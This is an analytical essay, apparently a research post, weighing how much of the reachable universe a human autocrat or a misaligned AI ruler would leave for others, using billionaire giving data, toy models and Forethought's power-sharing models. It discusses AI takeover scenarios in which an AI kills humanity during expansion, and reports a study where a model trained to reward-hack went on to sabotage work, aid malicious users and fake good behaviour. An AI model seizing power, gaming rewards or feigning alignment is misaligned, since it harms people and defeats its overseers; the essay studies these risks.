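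How much a ruler would leave for others depends mostly on what they eventually do with their savings, since someone who owns the reachable universe can't reinvest it in anything bigger. Many billionaires promise to give most of their money away when they die, but Barnett doesn't take this as much evidence of altruism, because the dead have hardly any selfish use for money. That objection is stronger for an autocrat. A ruler with access to superhuman medical research may never die, in which case a promise to give at death would never take effect.

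*Forbes* also counted lifetime giving by the 400 richest Americans on its 2023 list. Together they had given more than $250 billion to charity, less than 6% of their combined wealth. This figure compares all their past gifts with what they own now, while the earlier 6% compares a year's gifts with a year's assumed income, so the two don't confirm each other. The lifetime figure also leaves out whatever they will give later.

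People with ordinary incomes give a fairly similar share. In 2019, gifts and charity made up about 3% of a typical American household's spending, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. MacAskill and Moorhouse report very little correlation between how rich someone is and the proportion they give, and it may even be negative within rich countries.

This is evidence against one version of the sated ruler. If people's selfish wants ran out at $10 billion, someone with $11 billion would give away 9% of their fortune and someone with $200 billion would give away 95%. The share given is flat instead of rising steeply like this, as we would expect if people gave a fixed share. But this shows little about stopping points beyond any existing fortune. If selfish wants run out at one star system or one galaxy, nobody has come near the point where the generosity would begin, and existing charity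 would have to come from something else, perhaps habit, reputation or tax relief.

Someone with $100 billion has a million times as much as someone with $100,000. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶, so a ruler with 10²² Sun-like stars would have roughly 10³⁵ times as much power as all of humanity uses now. A pattern that holds across a factor of a million could easily fail somewhere in the next thirty-five powers of ten. I would put much more weight on the billionaire data if it showed giving rising or falling with wealth, because it would then at least suggest which desire fades faster.

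### From billionaires to an autocrat

In the 2024 exchange with Barnett about misaligned AI, Greenblatt rejected the possibility that humanity is 99.9% selfish. Greenblatt guessed that humans who kept control would be about 50% selfish, compared with about 90% on a naive extrapolation from billionaires. Elsewhere, Greenblatt suggested that humans might spend 10–20% of resources well, which fits the 50% guess if 20–40% of unselfish spending goes to good ends.

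| Selfish share | Left for others | Galaxies | Linear value if others get full use of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 billion | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 2 billion | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 20 million | 0.001 |

If value is linear in resources, the top and bottom rows differ in value by a factor of 500. If value instead levels off, reaching half its maximum at a share of one galaxy, all three rows score above 0.9999999 out of 1.

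Greenblatt is more hopeful than the billionaire figures suggest. The richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they call altruism, and Greenblatt expects those fractions to grow. Greenblatt also expects some people to think harder over time about what they value and to take advice from much smarter minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that abundance will probably raise the altruistic share, but they don't think this is a strong reason to expect most resources to go to altruism.

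The 50% is a guess about humanity as a whole, and an autocrat is one person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everybody is a fixed-share giver who would leave half. Whoever seizes power, others get 10 billion galaxies. Now suppose that half of all people are sated rulers who would leave nearly everything, and half are all-or-nothing rulers who would leave nothing. Humanity is still 50% selfish on average, and a linear judge still expects 0.5 from a ruler picked at random. The saturating judge's expected score falls from 1.00 to 0.50, because there is now an even chance that others get nothing. (A ruler who seized power isn't a random pick, and is probably worse than one.)

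The spending of real autocrats is hard to interpret, though it would seem to be better evidence than that of billionaires. Some of it looks like the insatiable wants described above. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until 2006, put up a gold-plated statue of himself that turned to face the sun. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the first president of Ivory Coast, built one of the largest churches in the world in his home town. These monuments show that such wants exist, but not how much of a universe the same men would have spent on them, since one golden statue might be enough for the ruler who builds it.

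Public spending is also ambiguous evidence of a ruler's motives. A king who builds roads and feeds the capital may care about his subjects, or he may need taxes and fear riots. A commenter on Davidson's notes makes this point about conquerors, who often had practical reasons to treat some people well because they needed them to stay in power. A ruler with an army of loyal AIs wouldn't need anyone, so any kindness that came only from needing people would stop.

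The same reasoning applies to cruelty. According to Davidson's notes, selfish people often behave badly because it gets them something. A person who already rules the world and has astonishing technology has less to gain by pushing others around. That makes the long-run result of a human takeover somewhat better than we would guess from the ruler's narcissism. A ruler who doesn't need other people loses one reason to be kind and one reason to be harsh, and we can't tell from past reigns which effect is larger.

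### Near wishes and far galaxies

A commenter on Davidson's notes gives a reason for optimism even if the ruler isn't generous. The commenter grants that power-hungry people can have terrible plans for the people around them, but thinks few have strong wishes about what happens in other galaxies. Caring about places they will never see requires being philosophical, which the commenter expects to be rare among people who grab power. If so, life would be bad where the dictator could watch it, somewhat better within easy reach of the dictator's messages, and pretty good across most of the universe.

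The argument needs a ruler who doesn't care about distant galaxies and also lets other people send ships to them, because a galaxy that nobody settles adds nothing to the valued share. The ruler controls who launches what, so the important decision is whether to let others go. If the ruler's selfish wants really do stop near home, letting others go takes almost nothing away from those wants, so even a tiny *m* in the sated ruler's function would be enough for the ruler to allow it.

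Another commenter thought the whole picture was obviously wrong. The commenter argued that most people do have views on how societies everywhere ought to live, some of them ugly, and saw no reason for a power-seeker to leave distant galaxies to anyone. The commenter would expect such a ruler to send out self-copying probes to turn all reachable matter into the form that best conserves energy. The aim would be to put off the ruler's own death until the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains.

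The Sun will give off about 10⁴⁴ joules over its life. A person with the living standard of the richest countries uses about 10 kilowatts, or 3 × 10¹¹ joules a year. If the ruler could store the Sun's output perfectly, it would sustain one person for more than 10³² years, which is over 10²² times the present age of the universe. A ruler would want more stars to prolong their own life only if they still thought, after 10³² years, that living twice as long was twice as good.

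Even a ruler who wants to live as long as possible couldn't use most of the reachable galaxies. Energy from a distant galaxy helps the ruler only if it can get back to them, and it can't travel faster than light. Nothing can return from beyond half the reachable radius, so a ruler on Earth can gather energy from at most an eighth of the galaxies, about 2.5 billion. The other 17.5 billion can't extend the ruler's life. Moving elsewhere first would only shrink the region the ruler could draw on.

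A wish for copies of oneself has no such limit. Each copy can live off the stars around it without sending anything back, so a ruler who wants as many copies as possible can fill all 20 billion galaxies. The same is true of monuments if the ruler doesn't mind never seeing them. By contrast, a ruler who hoards resources only to survive has no selfish use for the most distant galaxies.

The hoarder would also have little reason to fear settlers there, because nothing they built beyond that distance, including weapons, could ever reach Earth. The risk would be that ships bound for the far galaxies stopped at a nearer one on the way.

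## How much a misaligned AI would leave for others

An autocrat, however selfish, starts out with human wants. A misaligned AI may not, but the future it rules could still contain something that others value. The AI might keep humans alive, its aims might overlap with human ones, or its own life and projects might be worth something. One of these can happen without the others. For example, an AI might shelter every living person and turn the rest of the universe into paperclips, or kill everyone and fill the galaxies with music humans would have loved.

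### The price of sparing humanity

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares lists reasons that an AI merely indifferent to people would kill them. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. It could also use plants and animals as fuel. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and getting rid of them may be easier than watching them forever. So humans would survive only if the AI had some reason to spare them.

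Greenblatt thinks an AI's reason to spare people could be extremely weak, because sparing them would use up so little of its resources. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, attributes most of the loss to delay. An AI could build factories at full speed until it was able to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume boiling the oceans. Greenblatt expects the delay to be less than a month, and very probably less than a year. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, so a month's delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 80 billion of the AI's potential resources. Leaving the Earth's environment intact would take longer, but would probably still lose less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and keeping them only as software might lose a trillionth.

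The matter and energy that people use hardly affect the total. By a common rough estimate, present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. Similarly, humanity's power use of 2 × 10¹³ watts is about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. Even if the AI gave humanity a whole star system, it would give up only one star out of 10²², while a month's delay in expanding into space loses more than 100 billion.

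Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, similarly guessed in reply to Soares that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of what humanity earns is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would pay far more than that for odd purposes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

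An AI with a slight motive to leave resources for others might still not do so. An impatient AI might care far more about this month than about a distant galaxy. If several AIs were racing one another, a few days' head start could decide which of them gets most of the universe, even though that head start is worth almost nothing to them as a group. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Or the AI might never get round to acting on the motive, as people and companies rarely act on their smallest priorities.

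Greenblatt estimates that there is perhaps an 85% chance that an AI in control would have at least a slight motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that something would stop a slight motive from working. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that such a motive exists and works. After allowing for AIs with stronger motives, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15%. AIs that actively want people dead, or want to alter them beyond recognition, add about 4%. The takeover itself adds about 5%, since killing people might help an AI to win. The total chance of extinction is roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases about 35% of people die, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive.

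These estimates assume that an AI takeover has happened, and they depend on guesses. Greenblatt calls *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* low-effort and its topic very speculative. Greenblatt has since become a little more pessimistic, and in the discussion under the notes raises the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, but leaves extinction at about 25%.

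### Slight caring and slight shares

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky accept that keeping people alive would take very little of a powerful AI's resources. A person needs about 100 watts to live, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny amount for an AI that can harvest stars. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the AI would spare that power only if it preferred living humans to everything else it could do with it. Most people could easily keep the nearest anthill supplied with sugar, and don't. Yudkowsky makes the same point using money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just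 because it would make no difference to him.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that caring a hundredth as much about something doesn't mean giving it a hundredth of the resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, instead of spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cares a billionth as much about humans as about paperclips might give humans nothing, as the all-or-nothing ruler would.

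Greenblatt replies that the commenter is describing a slight preference, and that slight caring, in the sense that matters here, means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of whatever one has. Two invented AIs make the difference clearer:

- One AI sets aside a billionth of its resources for the people who were there before it. With 20 billion galaxies it has 20 to spend on them, and sparing them costs a quarter of one. If the universe turned out to be ten times smaller, its budget would be two galaxies and the cost would be smaller too, so it would still spare them.
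- The other AI values human survival as much as a thousand stars' worth of paperclips. If sparing people cost it one asteroid, it would do so gladly. But the delay costs it more than 100 billion stars' worth, so everyone dies. It cares as much as it ever did, and only the price has changed.

The commenter thought that people and committees often care in the first of these ways, but that AIs trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a system for results) probably wouldn't. Greenblatt agrees that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour humans just because they were using the atoms first. But people often care about something other than the final arrangement. Greenblatt thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

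*Being nicer than Clippy* draws the same distinction with a character who wakes up in an alien civilisation and could kill everyone there but doesn't. If the character's ethics consisted only of preferring certain patterns of matter, the aliens would almost certainly not be among those patterns. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* applies this to AIs. Most people wouldn't let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources, even if they would never have chosen to create one. AIs that learned from human writing might pick up the same attitude.

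AIs might also pick up a strange version of care for humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a small preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might also edit humans to suit its other tastes, as people who love nature might still edit out the parasites. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes in particular, but they argue that few of the possible ways of caring a little about humans would produce a life that humans would choose.

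The peaches argument settles the question for AIs of the second type, but nobody knows which type training would produce. Greenblatt, who is more hopeful than most of the critics, gives only about a 35% chance that a ruling AI would, for its own reasons, care enough about human survival to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on it. Much of Greenblatt's optimism comes from the possibility of trade. Aliens who care about humans might pay the AI to spare them, and Greenblatt also includes deals between parties that can never communicate, in which each works out what the other would offer and acts on it. Greenblatt gives a 75% chance that trade would be enough, provided that the AI cares about such deals and nobody pays more for something else. Soares agrees that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but would count most versions of this as death.

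### What survival is worth

If the AI spares humanity, the quarter of a galaxy it loses through delay goes to no one. Only what people receive afterwards counts towards the valued share, and that could be anything from a shelter to thousands of galaxies. The table gives the share, which is also the linear score, and two saturating scores, one for a judge who is half satisfied by a galaxy and one for a judge who is half satisfied by a single star system.

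| What the survivors get | Valued share | Half satisfied by a galaxy | Half satisfied by a star system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.5 |
| One galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 20 galaxies | 10⁻⁹ | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 galaxies | 10⁻⁶ | 0.99995 | 1.00 |

The last row shows the millionth that Greenblatt used in his 2024 exchange with Barnett. This is more than ten thousand times what an AI would lose by delaying a month to keep people alive, so an AI that cared only about their survival would have no reason to give that much, even if it were willing to. Greenblatt thinks there may be a 30% chance that an AI would be willing to give up more than a thousandth of its resources to save humanity, but it wouldn't have to, just as someone willing to pay $1,000 for a $1 medicine pays only $1. For people to receive a millionth, the AI would have to want them to flourish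 on a large scale, or to have promised them a fixed share.

If the AI leaves humanity a millionth of the universe, the linear judge scores the outcome 0.000001, while the judge who is half satisfied by a galaxy scores it almost 1. Yudkowsky and Soares take a view close to the linear judge's, and call it a cosmic tragedy for humanity to lose all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe, even if the survivors are happy. If there is also a 25% chance of extinction, the expected score falls to 0.00000075 for the linear judge and about 0.75 for the saturating judge.

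Life on a small share needn't be poor. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that people mistreat farm animals and conquered populations because they get something from them. A superintelligence would have no use for human labour or flesh, so it would gain nothing by making people's lives worse, and it could make them as good as physics allows within whatever resources it granted. But the matter around one star can support only so much thinking, so humans limited to that share could never become the equals of the AIs in charge, and in the very distant future they would run out of resources sooner than the AIs would.

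### Would the AI want what people want?

An AI could leave far more than a millionth if its own aims were partly human ones. Davidson relies on this possibility to argue that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Forethought's version of the argument starts with how human and AI minds are formed. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Society punishes bad behaviour, but it can't read people's thoughts or watch them all the time. AI developers can monitor a model constantly and choose what to reward, and they put a lot of effort into rewarding kindness and honesty. Davidson thinks today's models are already nicer than most people, and that a randomly chosen AI would probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person.

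But rulers aren't a random sample of people or AIs. A takeover is evidence that something went wrong, and it may lower our expectations of an AI's values more than a person's, because the range of values is much wider for future AIs. People's values vary within a fairly familiar range, and most people like friendship, games and pleasure.

Even if AIs would use the universe better than people on average, the AIs that seize power could use it worse than the people who do. As a toy example, suppose each possible ruler has a score for how well they would use the universe, in arbitrary units. Scores follow a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. If only those who score below −1 seize power, the people who do so average −1.5 and the AIs average −2.8, because AI scores vary more and so more of them are very low.

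Davidson then argues that this framing is too pessimistic about AIs. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their goals for the universe than on whether they respect the law and other people's property and freedom. Anyone who cares only about consequences has a reason to want control, whether their goals are good or bad. So an AI takeover is mainly evidence that developers failed to make the AI accept correction, and weaker evidence that they failed to give it good values. Seizing power is more closely linked to bad values in people, because those who would take the world for themselves tend to be narcissists, manipulators and psychopaths.

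To include this in the toy model, suppose the ruler seizes power when a separate trait, respect for rules, falls in the lowest 16% of its distribution, and let *ρ* be the correlation between that trait and good use of the universe. The average score of those who take over is then the overall average minus 1.53 × *ρ* × the standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.8 for people and 0.3 for AIs, the people who seize power average −1.2 and the AIs average −0.4. The AIs' average stays higher until their correlation reaches about 0.49. These numbers are invented, but they show that Davidson's conclusion depends on AIs being capable of breaking the rules while keeping most of their good values.

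Davidson also doubts that AIs would care about anything truly alien, because the world divides naturally into concepts that people and machines both learn, and developers will push models towards the ones people approve of. Barnett is similarly encouraged that GPT-4 was fairly easy to align, and argues that alignment seems to generalise about as well as other things that models learn. *Niceness is unnatural*, by contrast, argues that human kindness is full of particular details that evolution could easily have filled in differently, so a very different mind that developed something like kindness would probably end up with something people wouldn't recognise. An AI might also understand a human concept such as friendship without valuing it.

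### Training on automated rewards

Davidson raises the most serious objection to his own argument. Today's models are kind because people reward helpful, honest and harmless answers during training. But developers are running out of internet text, and future models may learn mostly from tasks such as games, programming and AI research, where a program checks the result and gives the reward. That training would favour traits that make a model productive. Davidson's examples include a love of clear plans and tidy code, a dislike of unnecessary steps, a desire to solve hard problems and an aversion to running out of time. An AI with these drives might do very little with the universe that people would care about.

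Davidson expects some kindness to survive if developers finish with the older kind of training, with the amount depending on the AI's job. An AI counsellor would get much more practice at being kind than an AI that designs factories. The AIs best placed to seize power are probably those that do research, engineering and logistics, and they might get the least practice. Developers could change this, for instance by training a programming AI in a simulated company where it has to deal with colleagues and customers and people sometimes check how it treated them.

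Research since Davidson wrote has made the objection stronger. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and fake good behaviour without being trained to. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. So adding some kindness at the end may not be enough. Breaking one rule can also go together with much worse values, as it would if the correlation in the toy model were high. However, when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly didn't pick up the other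 bad behaviour.

The model in that experiment couldn't have taken over anything. A more general worry is that training could teach a model to pursue reward for its own sake. Training on many tasks favours habits that help in all of them, such as pleasing the grader.

Davidson's argument depends on AIs not having aims like pleasing a grader. That aim is neither cruel nor selfish in a human way, and it is of no use to anyone else.

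### Whether an AI's wants would run out

Suppose an AI wants something useless and also cares a little about people. How much it leaves for them depends on whether the useless want is satiable, meaning that limited resources would almost fully meet it. If it is, the AI could give away nearly everything, as the sated human ruler did once comfort had lost its appeal.

Suppose an AI mainly wants to keep a high score stored in one computer. Storing the score takes hardly any resources, but the AI would want to protect it. Suppose that using *x* galaxies for protection leaves a 1/*x* chance of losing the score, that a safe score is worth 1 to the AI, and that each galaxy used for other people's ends is worth 10⁻¹² to it. Giving away all 20 billion available galaxies would then be worth only 0.02. One more galaxy of protection is worth about 1/*x*², which falls to 10⁻¹² when *x* is a million. The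 AI therefore keeps a million galaxies and gives away the other 99.995%. If it cared nothing about others, it would keep all 20 billion, because even the last galaxy would make the score very slightly safer.

The result holds only if the AI has no other want that would absorb all the resources. An AI that came out of automated training might have dozens of drives, and the one with the most slowly diminishing returns would get most of the universe. Drives for tidy code or for avoiding deadlines look easy to satisfy. A desire to solve hard problems doesn't, because there is no end of them, and a drive to make good use of resources is close to a drive to use them all. Davidson expects AIs with a mixture of drives to waste much of the future but still create a lot of value. That would follow if they divided resources between their drives, so that a kind drive with 5% of the weight got a billion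 galaxies. But if none of the drives had diminishing returns, the AI would give everything to the strongest and nothing to the kind one.

Opinions differ on which is more likely. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that a capable AI would end up maximising its single strongest motive at about 50%, because a mind that thinks hard about its own goals may be under pressure to settle on one. Another thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would be as insensitive to scale as people are, since an AI that barely noticed the difference between a thousand and a million of something would be bad at many tasks. Greenblatt finds it plausible that an AI's wants would level off to some extent, perhaps in very inhuman ways. The argument about tasks seems weak, because an AI could tell quantities apart accurately without always wanting more.

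Developers might be able to influence this. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill argues for training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and building institutions through which people can make credible contracts with them. An AI that needed few resources to be mostly satisfied would be averse to risk. If one star system half satisfied it, a guaranteed ten star systems would be worth 0.91 to it and an even chance of ruling the universe 0.5, so it should accept the ten star systems if it trusted people to keep their word. An AI that valued resources linearly would turn down anything less than half of the universe.

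But the AIs that could be satisfied with a limited share of resources are also the least likely to take over. Suppose half of misaligned AIs have satiable wants and try to seize power 10% of the time, while the other half have insatiable wants and try 90% of the time. If their attempts succeed equally often, nine out of ten AI rulers would have insatiable wants. Satiable wants would therefore make a takeover less likely, but a takeover would suggest that the AI had insatiable wants and would leave nothing for others. The same effect applies to human rulers, but it is probably weaker because people also seize power out of fear, rivalry or a sense of mission.

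### The worth of the AI's own life

So far, this section has counted whatever the AI spends on itself as lost. Barnett disagrees, seeing no impartial reason to rank human consumption above AI consumption. If AIs can have good lives, the workers in the paperclip factories might have them, and even a tiny proportion of such lives would outweigh everything the AI did for humans. If a thousandth of its resources went to running minds with good lives, that would be 20 million galaxies, a thousand times as much as the millionth for humans. An impartial judge would also have to count the autocrat's spending on himself, even if it filled 20 billion galaxies with blissful copies of one selfish person.

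Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they are just taking the side of humans. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* they describe themselves as technophiles who are wary of prejudice against AIs, and say that rushing to build superintelligence would ruin the hopes of people like them. They suspect that a superintelligence might pursue its version of curiosity without being conscious, leaving galaxies full of activity that nobody enjoyed. Even if the AI were conscious, it might have little reason to create minds with good lives, since a mind that designs factories may work just as well without enjoying it. Barnett's view therefore requires both that AIs can have lives that are good for them and that an AI pursuing its own ends would create many such lives, either because it wanted to or because its work required them.

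## What changes when several people hold power

Sole rule is a special case because a ruler who controls everything has nobody to trade with. When power is divided, trade can let someone who holds very little of it decide what happens to most of the universe.

This can happen because many people want only modest things from space. Someone who would be content with happy people throughout the Milky Way gets nothing from a galaxy ten billion light years away and would trade it away for very little. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. Museums and sentimental owners won't sell, but most collectors would rather have the money, so the millionaire can buy most of the coins with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth.

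### Trading near stars for far galaxies

Suppose 10,000 people share the reachable universe equally. Each gets 2 million galaxies and a ten-thousandth of the Milky Way, or about 50 million stars if it has the average 500 billion. All but one of them care only about the Milky Way. The other person wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with flourishing life, and offers to split their own 50 million Milky Way stars among the rest, about 5,000 each, in return for every distant galaxy. The sellers give up only galaxies they had no use for, and the buyer ends up with nearly all 20 billion. For someone who shares the buyer's aims and values resources linearly, the trade raises the value of the future from 0.0001 to almost 1.

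People can also trade because they differ in patience or attitude to risk. Someone who wants results soon might sell resources that won't be usable for a billion years, and someone who dislikes risk might sell a galaxy that aliens may already occupy. Forethought expects superintelligent advisers to find many such deals and to make contracts that nobody can break.

The "stratified utopia" mentioned earlier would apply this kind of trade to the whole cosmos. Everyday values would shape the Earth and the stars around it, and sweeping ones would shape the regions further out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group puts 99% of its concern on the Milky Way and 1% on everything else, while another cares equally about every galaxy. If each group takes half of everything, each gets half of what it wants. If the first group instead takes the Milky Way and the second takes the rest, the first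 gets 99% of what it wants and the second gets all but one part in 20 billion.

Trade doesn't work when people want different things from the same place. Two religions that both need the same hilltop can't settle their dispute by offering each other distant galaxies. Trade also does little for people who all want as many galaxies as possible. Even having similar values may not help. Two people who both want a universe full of worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

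### A model with three kinds of people

In *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, Forethought models how these trades depend on the number of people who hold power, and credits the idea to MacAskill. The model has three kinds of power-holder:

- Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping all beings, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing life.
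- Rivals also want as much of the universe as possible, but for something that rules out the bodhisattvas' aims, such as untouched wilderness or copies of themselves.
- Easygoers have satiable preferences and hardly care about anything beyond the Milky Way.

After an auction, easygoers hold the nearby resources, and bodhisattvas and rivals split the distant ones. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal resources, the value of the future is *B*/(*B* + *R*). This assumes that the bodhisattvas are right about what is good and that value is linear in resources.

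Suppose each of *N* power-holders is independently a bodhisattva with probability *p*, a rival with probability *q* and otherwise an easygoer. The chance that all of them are easygoers is (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*. Nobody then wants the distant galaxies, and the value is close to 0. Otherwise there is at least one buyer. Any given buyer is a bodhisattva with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), so on average the bodhisattvas get that fraction of the galaxies. The expected value is therefore:

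*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*]

In the table, one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva. Rivals are equally rare in the middle column, as in Forethought's example, while about one person in ten is a rival in the last column.

| Power-holders | Rivals 1 in 10,000 | Rivals about 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

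For a sole ruler, the formula reduces to *p*, however many rivals there are. A random ruler has a one-in-10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva and turning the whole universe to good ends. With many power-holders, the expected value is *p*/(*p* + *q*), which is 1/(*p* + *q*) times as high. That factor is 5,000 in the middle column and 10 in the last one. If there were no easygoers, it would be 1, and dividing power would gain nothing on average. Bodhisattvas hold a ten-thousandth of all power on average whether there is one ruler or a million, but when power is divided, they can trade their small share for much of what easygoers own and don't want.

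The share of people who are bodhisattvas, *p*, is a guess. Forethought estimates it by multiplying the chance that someone is firmly committed to doing the most good (0.1–50%), the chance that such a person reflects in the right way (10–50%) and the chance that they also start from the right intuitions (1–100%). The result ranges from one in a million to one in four. With *p* this uncertain, and rivals roughly as common as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in the number of power-holders adds a similar amount of expected value until there are about 100,000 to a million of them.

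The number of rivals is at least as important, and the two Forethought works suggest quite different figures. *The value of moral diversity* treats rivals as plausibly about as rare as bodhisattvas, because both must care about places they will never see. A rough guess in *Convergence and Compromise* implies that about one person in ten would have insatiable aims of some kind, as in the last column. The work also predicts that reflection and enormous wealth would make such aims more common. If that is right, a good minority could buy very little.

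Diminishing returns change the benefit of sharing power less than one might expect. Suppose the saturating judge who is half satisfied by one good galaxy likes what the easygoers would do with the Milky Way. A sole ruler then scores about 0.50, because most people are easygoers. With 10,000 power-holders the score rises to 0.82 if rivals are rare, and with a million it reaches 1.00. The total gain is about 0.5, the same as for the linear judge, but the saturating judge's score starts much higher.

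### An easygoing ruler who rules alone

On a linear view, the model assigns almost no value to a future under an easygoing sole ruler. The sated ruler described earlier had equally modest private wants but left all but one galaxy to others, because of a faint, lasting wish to help them. An easygoer has no wishes about distant galaxies. When several people hold power, others can buy those galaxies and benefit from them, but a sole ruler has no one to sell to.

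The result therefore depends on whether people with modest wants also have a faint, lasting wish about the rest of the universe, and whether the judge shares it. If one easygoer in ten has such a wish and the judge shares it, that person would devote nearly everything to good ends when ruling alone, so the expected value of a random sole ruler rises from 0.0001 to 0.1. Spreading power widely would still help, but only about tenfold instead of 5,000-fold. If every easygoer had a wish the judge shared, a sole ruler would do about as well as a million power-holders.

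The wish also has to be for the right thing. Forethought counts people who want galaxies full of human-like minds among the rivals, on the assumption that the best possible minds would be worth far more. On that assumption, a kind ruler who filled the universe with happy humans would score close to 0, while a judge who simply wanted many happy people would score the same future close to 1. Part of the disagreement about sole rulers is therefore about how narrowly the judge defines a good future.

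### Paying for what everyone wants a little

If most people have insatiable private aims, nobody will give up distant galaxies for little in return. They may still gain by agreeing to pool resources for something they all value slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy of copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Acting separately, they would all make copies. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, and so is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

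Suppose each person's satisfaction is *x* + *my*, where *x* is spending on their own private good, *y* is everyone's total spending on the shared good, and *m* is below 1. If *N* people each move one unit to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains *mN*, so they break even when *N* = 1/*m* and come out ahead when *N* is larger. If *m* is 1/1000, a hundred people would do better to keep spending on their private goods, and a thousand would break even.

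A sole ruler with these wants acts like the all-or-nothing ruler and gives nothing. Forethought guesses that *m* lies between a millionth and 1, with each power of ten equally likely. The chance that people would benefit from a deal is then a third with 100 power-holders, two-thirds with 10,000 and nearly 1 with a million. Even if they would benefit, they might not manage to reach a deal.

The next example adds basic comforts, which people value highly at first but less as they get more. Ten billion people have $100 trillion to spend. Each values every additional copy of themselves equally, and values the shared good only a five-billionth as much as the copies.

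| Who decides | Comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Under a deal to give together, each dollar a person gives brings ten billion dollars of the shared good. Even people who care about it very slightly therefore have reason to contribute, though acting together doesn't make them any kinder. With fewer than five billion people, the deal would fail, and they would spend nothing on the shared good.

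The ranking changes if private spending has diminishing returns. Suppose each person's satisfaction is √*x* + 0.1√*y*, where *x* is their private spending and *y* is total spending on the shared good. A sole ruler spends 1% on the shared good. A hundred people spend 50% if they act together, but only 0.01% if they act separately, because each has less money and so gains more from private spending. In this example, dividing power increases spending on the shared good only if people coordinate.

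Sole rule can even produce the best outcome of any arrangement. If people each want exactly one galaxy before anything else, and care too little about the shared good for a deal to be worthwhile, ten billion of them would keep ten billion galaxies, half of those reachable, while a sole ruler with the same wants would keep one. If people instead give a fixed share of their wealth regardless of what it achieves, as today's donors roughly seem to, neither the number of power-holders nor their ability to make deals affects the outcome.

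Paying for the shared good together is hard because everyone would rather let the others pay. If a contract takes effect only when everybody signs, one refusal is enough to block it. If 90% of signatures are enough, people will hope to be in the other 10%. Advanced technology might make this worse, because people could alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, and the organisers would then have no reason to ask them to pay. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people and spend the money on widely shared aims. That would mean spreading power among many people while keeping some authority over all of them.

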